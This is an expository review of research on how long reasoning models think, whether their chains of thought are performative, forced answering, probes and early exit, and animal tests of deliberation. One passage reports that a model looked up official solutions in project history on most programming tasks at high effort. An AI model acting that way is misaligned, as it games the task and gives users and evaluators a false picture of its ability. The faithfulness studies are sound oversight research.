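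Harder questions took two to three times as many tokens, yet the shorter attempts at a given question were more often right. These findings are compatible. Suppose a model attempts an easy question four times, using 2,000, 2,500, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, and only the longest attempt is wrong. It then attempts a hard question four times, using 9,000, 12,000, 14,000 and 17,000 tokens, and only the shortest attempt is right. The model averages 3,375 tokens on the easy question and 13,000 on the hard one, but on both questions its shortest attempt is right and its longest is wrong. A trace of 7,000 tokens would be unusually long for the easy question and unusually short for the hard one, so an observer learns little from a trace's length without knowing how much the model usually writes on that question.

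Longer attempts were less accurate, so the answers a model proposes within an attempt are probably not independent. If the model simply proposed independent answers until one passed its check, every proposal would have the same odds, and an answer accepted after ten rejections would be as likely to be right as one accepted immediately. The proposals may instead share an error. For example, a model that misreads the question at the start may reject one answer after another and still end with a wrong one.

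The wording of the traces fits this explanation. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm", which often mark a change of direction. In mathematics, the distilled DeepSeek model used an average of 95 of them in correct attempts and 352 in incorrect ones. Correct attempts usually had fewer even among traces of similar length. The count is crude, because the list also included "but" and "however". If these words mark rejected ideas, the failed attempts contained more deliberation than the successful ones.

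The pattern weakened on the science questions. In the hardest third, wrong answers were not longer than right ones for any of the four models. These questions were multiple-choice, so some right answers may have been lucky guesses at the end of a failed attempt.

### Overthinking

Researchers call it overthinking when a model writes far more than a problem needs, especially if the extra text makes its answer worse. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. They divide reasoning into a loop of proposing an approach, developing it and checking the result, and describe how each stage can go wrong. A model may propose many approaches without pursuing any of them far enough, write hundreds of tokens to develop the answer to a trivial sum,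 or fail to notice that it already has the right answer. Some of this is deliberation with a faulty evaluation step, but a model that writes a long answer to a trivial sum may not be considering any alternatives.

Some experiments change the amount of reasoning directly. When accuracy falls as test-time compute increases, the effect is called inverse scaling. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested models on stories about what one character believes another character believes. When they raised the effort setting of OpenAI's o3 from lowest to highest, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 69.3% on the most complex set of stories but changed little on two simpler sets. Qwen3-8B scored 48.1% on the most complex set when it reasoned freely, and 70.6% when the researchers cut off its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

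A limit on output may explain part of this. Gong and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. That is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at that length. Some of these responses may have hit the cap before reaching an answer. If so, cutting off the reasoning at 1,500 tokens would have helped simply by leaving space to answer. Hassid and colleagues excluded attempts that hadn't finished reasoning within their limit, so the limit can't explain why their longer attempts did worse.

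### Puzzles that defeated the models

Length can also fall as problems get harder. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models on puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

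The models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until accuracy fell almost to zero. Near that point they began to write less, although most were well below their token limits. The drop in length was largest for o3-mini and smallest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are out of date. But the results show that a short trace can mean either that a problem was easy or that the model made no progress on it.

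Shojaee and colleagues used a simulator to check each complete solution in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tried wrong solutions before finding a correct one. On the hardest puzzles, it never found a correct solution and often stuck with an early wrong attempt. The medium puzzles are the best evidence of deliberation in the chain of thought, because the model wrote down proposals, abandoned them and ended with a better one.

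Familiarity seems to have mattered here too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the web. The models did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt contained the algorithm for it. Following an algorithm doesn't require choosing between plans, so those failures probably came mainly from trouble carrying out a long procedure.

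In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen objected that some of the puzzles were unfair. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people if the boat holds three, and a full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi may not fit within a model's output limit. At ten tokens per move, 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. These objections don't explain the earliest failures. Models began to fail at eight disks, which need about 2,550 tokens, and the river puzzle with three pairs has a solution. But the objections could explain the shorter traces on the largest puzzles, since a model has good reason to stop if it predicts that its answer won't fit or that it won't find one.

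### How training sets length

Training can teach a model when to stop. A reward based only on correct answers still favours longer traces if they are more often right. DeepSeek-R1, for example, wrote longer traces as its training progressed and its results improved. If developers also penalise the model for every token, the best length depends on how much each extra token improves the chance of a correct answer.

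Suppose a model has to decide in advance how long to write. Each thousand tokens has a chance q of finding the answer if the model hasn't found it yet. The nth thousand then raises the chance of success by

q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

If a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and every thousand tokens subtracts c, the model should keep adding tokens as long as the next thousand raise its probability of answering correctly by more than c.

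| Problem | Chance of finding the answer per thousand tokens (q) | Best length if c = 0.01 | Best length if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 6,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
| Hard | 20% | 14,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| Very hard | 5% | 32,000 tokens | 0 tokens |

With a low penalty per token, length rises steadily with difficulty. With a high penalty, it rises a little and then drops to zero, because on the very hard problem even the first thousand tokens add less benefit than penalty. This rise and fall resembles the pattern on the puzzles, though nobody has shown that a token penalty caused it there. The same design could produce either pattern, depending on the penalty the developers chose, as with the ponder cost in Graves's networks. The calculation does not depend on whether the model uses its tokens to compare answers.

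*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes five open-weight models whose developers set reasoning length in different ways. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to respond to an effort level named in its instructions, whereas Qwen3's reasoning is cut off when it reaches a budget. DeepSeek trained specialist versions of V4 with different length penalties and then combined them into one model. Kimi K3's training penalises attempts that exceed a token budget set for each problem, and Inkling's penalises every token by an amount that depends on the requested effort. "High effort" can therefore mean different things in different models, and differences in their token counts may reflect training more than how each model decides.

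In distillation, a model trained on another model's outputs also learns their typical length. Hassid and colleagues collected ten solutions to each of 1,000 questions from QwQ-32B and fine-tuned copies of another model on either the shortest or the longest solutions. On competition mathematics, the copy trained on short solutions averaged 16,700 tokens and 57.9% accuracy, and the copy trained on long ones averaged 18,100 tokens and 56.0%. Both copies were trained on the same questions, so the difference in length came from the solutions.

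Copying another model's traces may also weaken the link between length and difficulty. That could explain why the imitators Hu and Wang described matched human response times less closely than the models they copied (0.34 against 0.64). The imitators may have learned how long a solution to each kind of problem usually is, but not how to adjust that length to the particular problem. Or they may have found different problems hard because they were smaller. The distilled DeepSeek model in Hassid and colleagues' table supports the second explanation. It learned from R1's traces by imitation alone, yet it wrote about three times as much on the questions it found hardest as on those it found easiest. So imitation doesn't always destroy the link, at least on familiar kinds of problem.

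### What users of deployed models can observe

Providers of commercial models often hide the chain of thought but charge for its tokens. Users can see the bill, the time an answer took and, on many models, the effort setting they selected. Sun and colleagues tested eight recent models at every available setting on mathematics, science and two sets of programming tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, where the extra effort was unnecessary, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

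On these tasks, the effort setting raised the cost of easy and hard problems alike, acting more like a multiplier than the ceiling Hu and Wang described. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on the always-solved tasks in one programming set rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Part of the increase came from the number of model calls per task, which rose from 14.7 to 28.4, because each call reprocesses the growing record of earlier ones. According to Anthropic's documentation, as Sun and colleagues describe it, effort also affects how much a model plans and how many tools it uses, as well as how long it reasons.

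Some of the extra work was evaluation. On one set of programming tasks, all eight models checked their work more often at high effort, whether or not they passed. But high effort also led to behaviour that involves little deliberation. Where a project's history contained the official solution, GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. Both kinds of work use tokens and add to the bill. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably lower the bill. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost more than four times as much without reasoning.

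With adaptive thinking, the model determines whether to reason before it answers. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a set of 18 dilemmas with no right answer, such as candour versus care for a colleague, and asked for a single letter in reply. They repeated each dilemma 40 times at each of five effort levels.

| Effort level | Draws with thinking | Consistency of choices (0 to 1) |
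|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 0.947 |
| Medium | 0% | 0.961 |
| High | 3.3% | 0.956 |
| Extra high | 11.2% | 0.925 |
| Maximum | 21.8% | 0.936 |

Even at maximum effort, the model answered without visible thinking nearly four times out of five. A consistency of 0.94 means it took the same side of a dilemma about 39 times out of 40 on average, and this didn't change when it thought more often. The index doesn't show whether it switched sides on any dilemma between effort levels. Still, one would expect these results from a model that nearly always accepts its first proposal. It might have weighed both options within a single forward pass, or it might have had a fixed response to each dilemma.

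The thinking rate also depended on details that have little to do with the decision. In another test at maximum effort, with the dilemmas in Korean and thinking explicitly switched on, Claude Opus 5 thought on 68.3% of draws. The older Claude Opus 4.8 showed the opposite pattern, thinking on 78% of draws in English and 21% in Korean. An observer who didn't know the prompt's language could easily mistake these gaps for differences in how hard the models found the dilemmas.

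### Timing an answer

Response time can reveal hidden reasoning when little else affects it. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, sending one request at a time. With adaptive thinking at low effort, 543 of 1,200 answers arrived within 2.1 seconds, and 96.1% of these used no thinking tokens. The later answers used a median of 225. Response time therefore separated answers with visible reasoning from those without it fairly well.

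The longer answers also tended to gain more over automatic rejection. Those with more than 400 thinking tokens gained about ten times as much as those with none. But rejecting gains nothing by definition, so the model may just have thought longer before accepting. Barazandeh and colleagues also point out that they can't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of the decision's difficulty.

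A second experiment in the study is more informative about deliberation. Barazandeh and colleagues classed a decision as easy if two simple rules, one using the latest measurement and the other the average, both gave the best answer, and as hard if neither did. The median answer time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 seconds on hard ones for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 1.3 to 10.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. Opus still chose the best action on 88% of the hard decisions, while smaller models without thinking managed 17% to 28%. The slower models may have tried a shortcut, found that it failed and looked further, or they may have recognised that the measurements needed a longer calculation and carried it out without considering a shortcut.

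Response time is an unreliable measure of a model's effort when many users share a server. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor and increased the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The average answer in thinking mode grew only from 1,359 to 1,430 tokens, but the time it took to arrive rose from 39 to 87 seconds.

### Does a longer answer mean the model considered an option?

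In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) had models play a game in which they choose between baskets of hidden prizes. The player can spend two points to reveal each prize before choosing. Some rounds begin with the offer of a default basket, which the player can accept or decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run in rounds with a default as in rounds without one. At first, this looks like evidence that the model was evaluating the proposed basket.

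Cherep and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens "may" come from reasoning about the nudge, and one detail favours this explanation. A player who accepts the default finishes the round at once, without revealing any prizes, so a model that accepted it by reflex should have used fewer tokens. People accepted the default 88% of the time, and Gemini's rate did not differ significantly from theirs. If Gemini accepted about that often, most of its rounds with a default were short, and the extra tokens probably went into reasoning before its first move.

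The content of that reasoning is unknown. Gemini may have compared the default with what it could expect from searching, which would be deliberation. It may also have worked through the game's additional rules, or written more just because the prompt contained an unusual offer. A model can also respond to a nudge without evaluating it. GPT-4o accepted the default every time, even when another basket was better.

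Options in a prompt can also change how a model works. When Gong and colleagues removed the multiple-choice answers from their most complex stories, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B became much more accurate. The researchers concluded that the models had been looking for the most likely answer on the list instead of working it out from the story. Comparing listed answers is a form of evaluation, even if it makes the model less accurate. If Gemini did something similar with the default basket, the default should lengthen its chain of thought more when the basket is close in value to the alternatives than when it is clearly better or worse. If the added length stayed the same whatever the basket contained, that would fit better with a fixed reaction to being offered a default.

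## Is a model still deciding while it writes its reasoning?

On easy questions, a reasoning model can often give its final answer before it has written any reasoning. On harder ones, it often settles on an answer well before it stops writing. The remaining text may contribute nothing, or it may check an answer that the model could still change. The length of the reasoning doesn't show which is happening, so researchers interrupt the chain of thought to see what the model would answer at that point.

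### Asking for an answer early

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this method, known as forced answering, to test whether written reasoning is faithful, that is, whether it reflects the process that produced the answer. They had a language model reason through eight multiple-choice tests, then cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what remained. If the answer stops changing partway through, the rest of the reasoning may be post-hoc, written after the model had settled on its conclusion.

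The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. These changes didn't necessarily improve accuracy. On a summary measure of how much the text changed answers, a test of logical reasoning ranked second only to algebra, yet accuracy on that test rose only from 42% to 43%.

Psychologists use a similar method with people. In the two-response task, a person gives the first answer that comes to mind, then answers again after as much thought as they like. *Adieu Bias*, which used problems like the one about nurses and doctors, allowed three seconds for the first answer. People also had to remember a pattern of dots while answering, which limited their capacity to deliberate. Bago and De Neys used the task in four experiments (*Cognition*, accepted 2016) to test the common assumption that people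 start with a quick heuristic answer and correct it by slower thought. According to the summary of the research in *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, the vast majority of people who give the analytical answer after rethinking had already given it the first time.

Those people may have spent the extra time checking their answer, or they may have just waited and repeated it. Forced answering leaves the same ambiguity, but it avoids one problem with the human task. People may be reluctant to change an answer they have already stated, whereas researchers can force an answer from a copy of a model's partial text without affecting the original.

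### Three ways to read the answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for performative reasoning, which is reasoning a model keeps writing after it has in effect fixed its answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU that mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

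They tried three ways of predicting each model's final answer from a partial chain of thought. A probe read the model's activations, and forced answering made the model choose an option. A monitor, which was another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), read only the text and reported which option the reasoning had reached, if any. On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On the science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

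To measure performativity, Boppana and colleagues plotted each method's accuracy against position in the chain of thought and smoothed the curves. They then calculated how much the probe's and monitor's slopes differed at every 5% of the chain, and averaged the differences. For example, if accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% for the probe and from 15% to 95% for the monitor, the slopes are 0.1 and 0.8 per full chain of thought, and the score is 0.7.

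| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, mainly recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, mainly recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The score can miss a constant gap. If the probe's accuracy rises from 35% to 75% and the monitor's from 15% to 55%, the slopes are equal and the score is zero, even though the probe is always 20 points ahead. R1's score of 0.012 therefore means that the probe and the monitor improved at nearly the same rate. The model could still have had answers that its text didn't yet reveal. For gpt-oss-120b, the score on hard questions was still about half the score on recall questions, so difficulty doesn't reliably remove the effect, but that model writes fewer steps, which makes its curves noisier.

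Different measures of performativity can also give different results. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared how often models commit to an answer by the midpoint of their reasoning with how closely the text keeps pace with that commitment. Across 56 combinations of model and test, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.048.

Performativity also depends on the model's ability. With the smallest version of R1 (1.5 billion parameters), the probe started near chance on the recall questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A small model may have to work out an answer that a large model can recall from memory.

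### Do changes of direction reflect changes of mind?

If a model writes "wait" and starts again, it may have changed its internal answer, or it may have learned to write that way. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label the reasoning steps that showed backtracking, a sudden realisation or a reconsideration. In 215 of 522 R1 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence in an answer was at least 90% from start to finish. These responses contained 20 labelled steps per thousand, compared with 45 in the others.

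This suggests that changes of direction often reflect real uncertainty. But the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in internal confidence is too strong. The confident responses still had nearly half as many per step as the comparison group. That group also included any response that failed the 90% test, so the probe's confidence might have stayed near 60% throughout some of them.

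Boppana and colleagues checked whether changes of direction came within ten steps of a shift of at least 20% in the probe's confidence, but the timing was inconsistent. On recall questions, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as at other times, but this wasn't true on the science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, changes of direction tended to come before the shifts. These patterns also changed substantially with the size of the window or the threshold, so they don't establish whether the text follows internal changes or causes them.

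### The sentence that settles the answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the effect of each sentence. They tested three models on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. After every sentence, they forced an answer and recorded pᵢ, the model's confidence in the answer it gave. The effect of sentence i is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence the most. If confidence after each of five sentences is 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.93, the boundary is the fourth sentence, which adds 0.65.

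The transition was usually sharp: in 3,119 chains of thought from gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 26B A4B often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Confidence then stayed high until the end, and nearly all forced answers matched the final one. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer.

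They kept only cases in which reasoning helped, dropping those where the model was right without any reasoning and those where its confidence in the right answer rose by less than 50 percentage points. This removed many of the cases in which a model's first proposal was already good enough. Every remaining chain of thought had to contain a large rise in confidence, although the rise could have been gradual.

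Averages can hide sharp transitions. Suppose ten chains of thought each settle on an answer in a single sentence, the first after 10% of its length, the second after 20%, and so on. Average confidence will rise steadily to the end, although nine of the ten answers settled before then. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found that, for nearly all its models, the average probability of the final answer kept rising as the model saw more of its reasoning, and took this as a sign that the models were using that reasoning. They probably were using some of it, but the average can't show how much text came after each answer had settled. The same is true of R1's gradual curves on the science questions.

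Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often gave answers with high confidence that it later abandoned. On one set of mathematics problems, chains of thought with these intermediate guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Chains with more guesses were also longer on three of the four test sets. Deliberation would produce this pattern if each rejected guess took more text.

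However, some of these guesses may be subtotals from unfinished calculations rather than candidate answers. The same guesses often came up at similar points in separate attempts at a problem, but this would happen with both tempting wrong answers and necessary intermediate results.

To test the boundary in another way, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by up to 5. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the final answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered 20% of the numbers before it. But when they altered the earlier numbers, they also removed all the text after the boundary, so the model could not correct the errors there. The later text still had some effect on the answer, which changed in 28% of runs when they altered half the numbers in that text.

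### Stopping once the answer settles

A system can stop writing once a probe detects that the model has settled on an answer. This avoids generating the remaining tokens, whereas exiting at an intermediate layer saves only part of the computation for each token. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 when the probe was 95% confident on recall questions, which cut tokens by 68%, and when it was 80% confident on science questions, which cut them by 50%. R1 kept 97% of its accuracy in both cases. Their abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on recall questions and 30% on science questions.

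Scalena and colleagues report token savings of up to 55%, although they give 35% in their conclusion. With gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of tokens but kept only 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, early exit saved only 6% of tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, so it evidently depended on some of the text that early exit removed.

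### An early answer can still change

A probe can assign high confidence to an answer that the model later rejects. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, R1 was asked what a command prints in Python 3, and the probe reached 90% confidence in the Python 2 answer. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Anyone who had stopped at 90% confidence would have wrongly concluded that the model had already decided.

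Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found a similar problem with forced answering in versions of Olmo 3 7B. The models could often add four-digit and six-digit numbers correctly before any reasoning, but accuracy fell sharply once the reasoning began and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, at most 19% of answers were right and stayed right at every later point. A model interrupted partway through a sum may report a partial result even if it could still work out the total, so low accuracy in the middle doesn't prove that it could no longer do so.

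The written text could also override an answer that a model could give immediately. Dalton took ten sums that two versions of the model got right without reasoning, and gave both versions a complete chain of thought for each sum that ended in a wrong answer. One version repeated the wrong answer on all ten sums, and the other on seven.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, also found early answers that later text could still change. On most of their yes-or-no tasks, a probe could predict a model's answer well just before the reasoning began. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found often reversed the answer. But they did this at every token of the reasoning, so the result shows that the direction affects the answer, not that the model had fixed its answer in advance. Replacing the reasoning with dots usually left the answer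 unchanged, but on a task about spotting anachronisms, misleading reasoning reversed more than half of the answers in every model.

A probe that seems to detect a decision may instead be predicting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on a puzzle in which a model names several candidates before choosing one. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, one probe predicted that name with 97% accuracy, while another predicted the final answer with 22% accuracy, close to chance. This doesn't explain every case in which a probe can predict the answer early. In Qwen3-8B's reasoning on MMLU, the final answer was easier to decode than the next option, even before the text had mentioned any option.

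### Checking without changing

*Drop the Act* (2026) treats every step after the first correct forced answer as performative. If the model could answer one of Dalton's sums correctly at the start, nearly all its reasoning on that sum would be performative, even if it would have given a wrong answer when stopped halfway. Any later check would also be performative under this rule, although checking a single proposal is deliberation if the model would have rejected a bad one.

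Most checks leave the answer unchanged. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They identified each point where a model reached a possible answer and examined what followed. Between 17% and 48% of tokens came after the first answer, but accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. More than 90% of the later passages confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one.

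Checks can be useful even when they confirm most first answers. If 95% of first answers are right, a perfect checker will confirm 95% of them. A better measure is how often the model catches the wrong ones. On the hardest problems in the study, the models were only 30% to 80% accurate, so many wrong answers went uncorrected. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, so the number of checks is a poor guide to how much an answer needs checking.

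A model's checks on its own answers can be very weak. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined what DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ wrote after giving an answer. R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the format, while QwQ corrected none and made three right ones wrong. When prompted to look for the cause of an error and consider other approaches, the models corrected 43 of 62 answers they had previously failed to correct. They could therefore evaluate answers better than they usually did, although the prompts may have hinted that something was wrong. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored its own work more effectively.

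A real check can also be prone to the same mistakes as the reasoning it checks. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without revealing which model had written each answer. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. Suppose a model accepts 40% of other models' wrong answers. If its odds of accepting its own are four times as high, it accepts about 73% of them and still rejects the other 27%.

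Training on checks may also improve the first answer. When Kang and colleagues trained models on reasoning that reached an answer six times instead of once, accuracy rose by about four percentage points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. The training seems to have amortised some of the benefit of deliberation by building it into the first answer.

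### Telling a check from a repetition

Researchers can learn more by changing what a model has written than by reading it early. Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue. If the final answer changed, the model was probably using the text. If it stayed the same, they counted this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, but the model might instead have corrected the mistake.

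Replacing the model's first answer and then letting it continue would help separate these possibilities. The researchers would replace some right answers with wrong ones and some wrong answers with right ones.

| How the model treats the written answer | Wrong answer replaces its right one | Right answer replaces its wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and keeps its original answer | Ends with the right answer | Ends with the wrong answer |
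| Accepts whatever is written | Ends with the wrong answer | Ends with the right answer |
| Checks it reliably | Ends with the right answer | Ends with the right answer |

Only a model that checks the written answer would do well in both conditions. A model that checks poorly would score in between, so researchers would need many trials and a comparison with unchanged answers. They could also make the model answer at several later points to see whether it accepted the replacement before rejecting it.

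*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a related experiment in which models had to continue from reasoning that contained an error. A model trained to verify its own solutions recovered more often than the original model or one trained only to produce solutions. This training also significantly reduced the number of tokens it needed to solve problems, so a model can become better at evaluating its work while writing less.

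## Which experiments can tell deliberation from a well-trained reaction?

The most informative experiments change a task so that a familiar choice becomes wrong, then check whether behaviour changes before the system can learn from its mistakes. A system that evaluates its options should drop the old choice, while one that only reacts should repeat it. Psychologists have long tested animals and people this way without timing them. However, a reactive system with enough varied training can pass many of these tests, so researchers also need to measure compute and intervene inside the network.

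### Making a reward worthless

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes outcome devaluation as the traditional gold standard for showing that an animal predicts the outcomes of its actions. Suppose a rat learns to press a left lever for cherry pellets and a right lever for banana pellets. The experimenter then pairs cherry pellets with illness, away from the levers. When the rat returns, the levers no longer deliver anything, so it can't learn from new pellets. If it considers what each lever used to produce, it should prefer the right lever. If it presses only because pressing was rewarded in the past, it should treat both levers alike. The second lever also shows whether the rat has just lost interest in food.

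In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training spent 45 minutes filling up on one of two flavours of a nutritional drink. They then pressed a lever less if they had just had the flavour it used to deliver. According to Akam and colleagues, extensive training can make animals insensitive to this drop in the reward's value (devaluation). The animals first choose an action for its outcome and later perform it out of habit, much like amortised computation.

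An animal can fail this test and still have compared its options. For example, it may have stored a score for each lever during training and now press the lever with the higher score, even though the scores are outdated.

### Choosing in two steps

The two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, tests whether choices depend on knowledge of where actions lead. Suppose a player chooses between a red train and a blue train. The red train goes to the coast on 80% of trips and to the hills the other 20%, and the blue train does the reverse. One destination gives a prize on 90% of visits and the other gives one on 10%, and these odds occasionally swap without warning. The player takes the red train, ends up in the hills and wins a prize.

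A model-free learner strengthens whatever action came before a reward, so it becomes more likely to take the red train again. A model-based learner uses a model of its environment, in this case its knowledge of the routes. It works out the value of each train as

V(train) = P(coast | train) × V(coast) + P(hills | train) × V(hills).

If it now estimates that the hills give a reward 90% of the time and the coast 10%, the red train is worth 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 and the blue train 0.74, so it should switch to blue.

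| Last trip | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual destination, prize | Repeat its choice | Repeat its choice |
| Unusual destination, prize | Repeat its choice | Switch |
| Usual destination, no prize | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual destination, no prize | Switch | Repeat its choice |

The number of prizes won may not distinguish deliberation from a trained reaction. In the original task, each first choice leads to its usual destination only 70% of the time, and the chances of a prize drift slowly. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) found in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* that planning brings no advantage under these conditions. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, model-based and model-free learners both won about 56% of the time on the original task. On a simpler version with more reliable routes and rewards, the model-based learner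 won 65% of the time and the model-free one 59%.

### Planning with a fixed amount of compute

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network with 48 memory units on a similar task. The training algorithm was model-free and adjusted the weights according to whether rewards were larger or smaller than predicted. At each step, the network received its current location, last action and last reward. It trained on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each.

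Wang and colleagues then froze the network's weights and tested it on 300 new episodes. Its behavior followed a purely model-based pattern. Because the weights could no longer change, the network must have tracked the changing rewards through the activity of its memory units. They call this meta-reinforcement learning, because one learning algorithm had produced another, faster one inside the network. The network also predicted future rewards, and its prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based planner.

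The network updates the same units once at every step, whether the last trip was usual or unusual. Measuring compute would show no difference between the choices, even though their pattern looks like planning. Model-based behaviour therefore doesn't require variable compute.

### Habits that look like plans

The model-based pattern doesn't prove that the network plans. Akam and colleagues showed that a simulated agent could produce it with four fixed rules. After a prize at the coast, the agent takes the red train, and after a prize in the hills, it takes the blue one. After a trip without a prize, it takes the train that usually goes to the other destination. The agent matches the model-based column of the table without predicting where a train will go.

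This habit depends only on the last trial, so researchers can detect it by checking whether earlier trials also influence the choice. Wang and colleagues examined how the previous five trials influenced the choices of their network and of rats, and concluded that the rats' pattern ruled out a model-free alternative.

A subtler strategy can pass that check. Akam and colleagues' second agent keeps a running estimate of which destination currently gives better rewards, and uses a fixed rule to choose a train in each case. It wins about as often as a planner and behaves very similarly. The researchers could tell the two apart by fitting models to the choices, but they had simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, whereas people usually complete about 200.

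Wang and colleagues' network could have learned such a strategy, because the routes stayed the same throughout its million training trials. In an earlier paper, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), they reported similar results on a slightly different task and suspected that their network was a model-free system with a suitable way of representing the situation.

Even this strategy may involve deliberation. An agent that keeps a running estimate of which destination gives the reward is weighing two possibilities, each tied to one train, much as an accumulation model weighs two options. The two-step task tests whether a system predicts the consequences of its actions, but a system can also evaluate actions in other ways.

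Researchers can make imitation harder by changing the routes as well as the rewards. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a two-step task in which the usual and unusual destinations occasionally swap. If the red train now usually goes to the hills, the rule "after a prize in the hills, take the blue train" fails. A planner can update its knowledge of the routes and recalculate. But a network trained on many such swaps might learn a larger set of rules that covers them.

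### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models, but the results so far don't show whether the models deliberate. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B a simple two-step task in text. The model did better than chance and often learned the best choices. Of the three learning rules they compared, Q-learning matched its choices best. Q-learning is a model-free method that stores a score for each action in each situation. But they did not test a model-based planner against these rules, and their task had no unusual destinations, which normally separate planning from habit.

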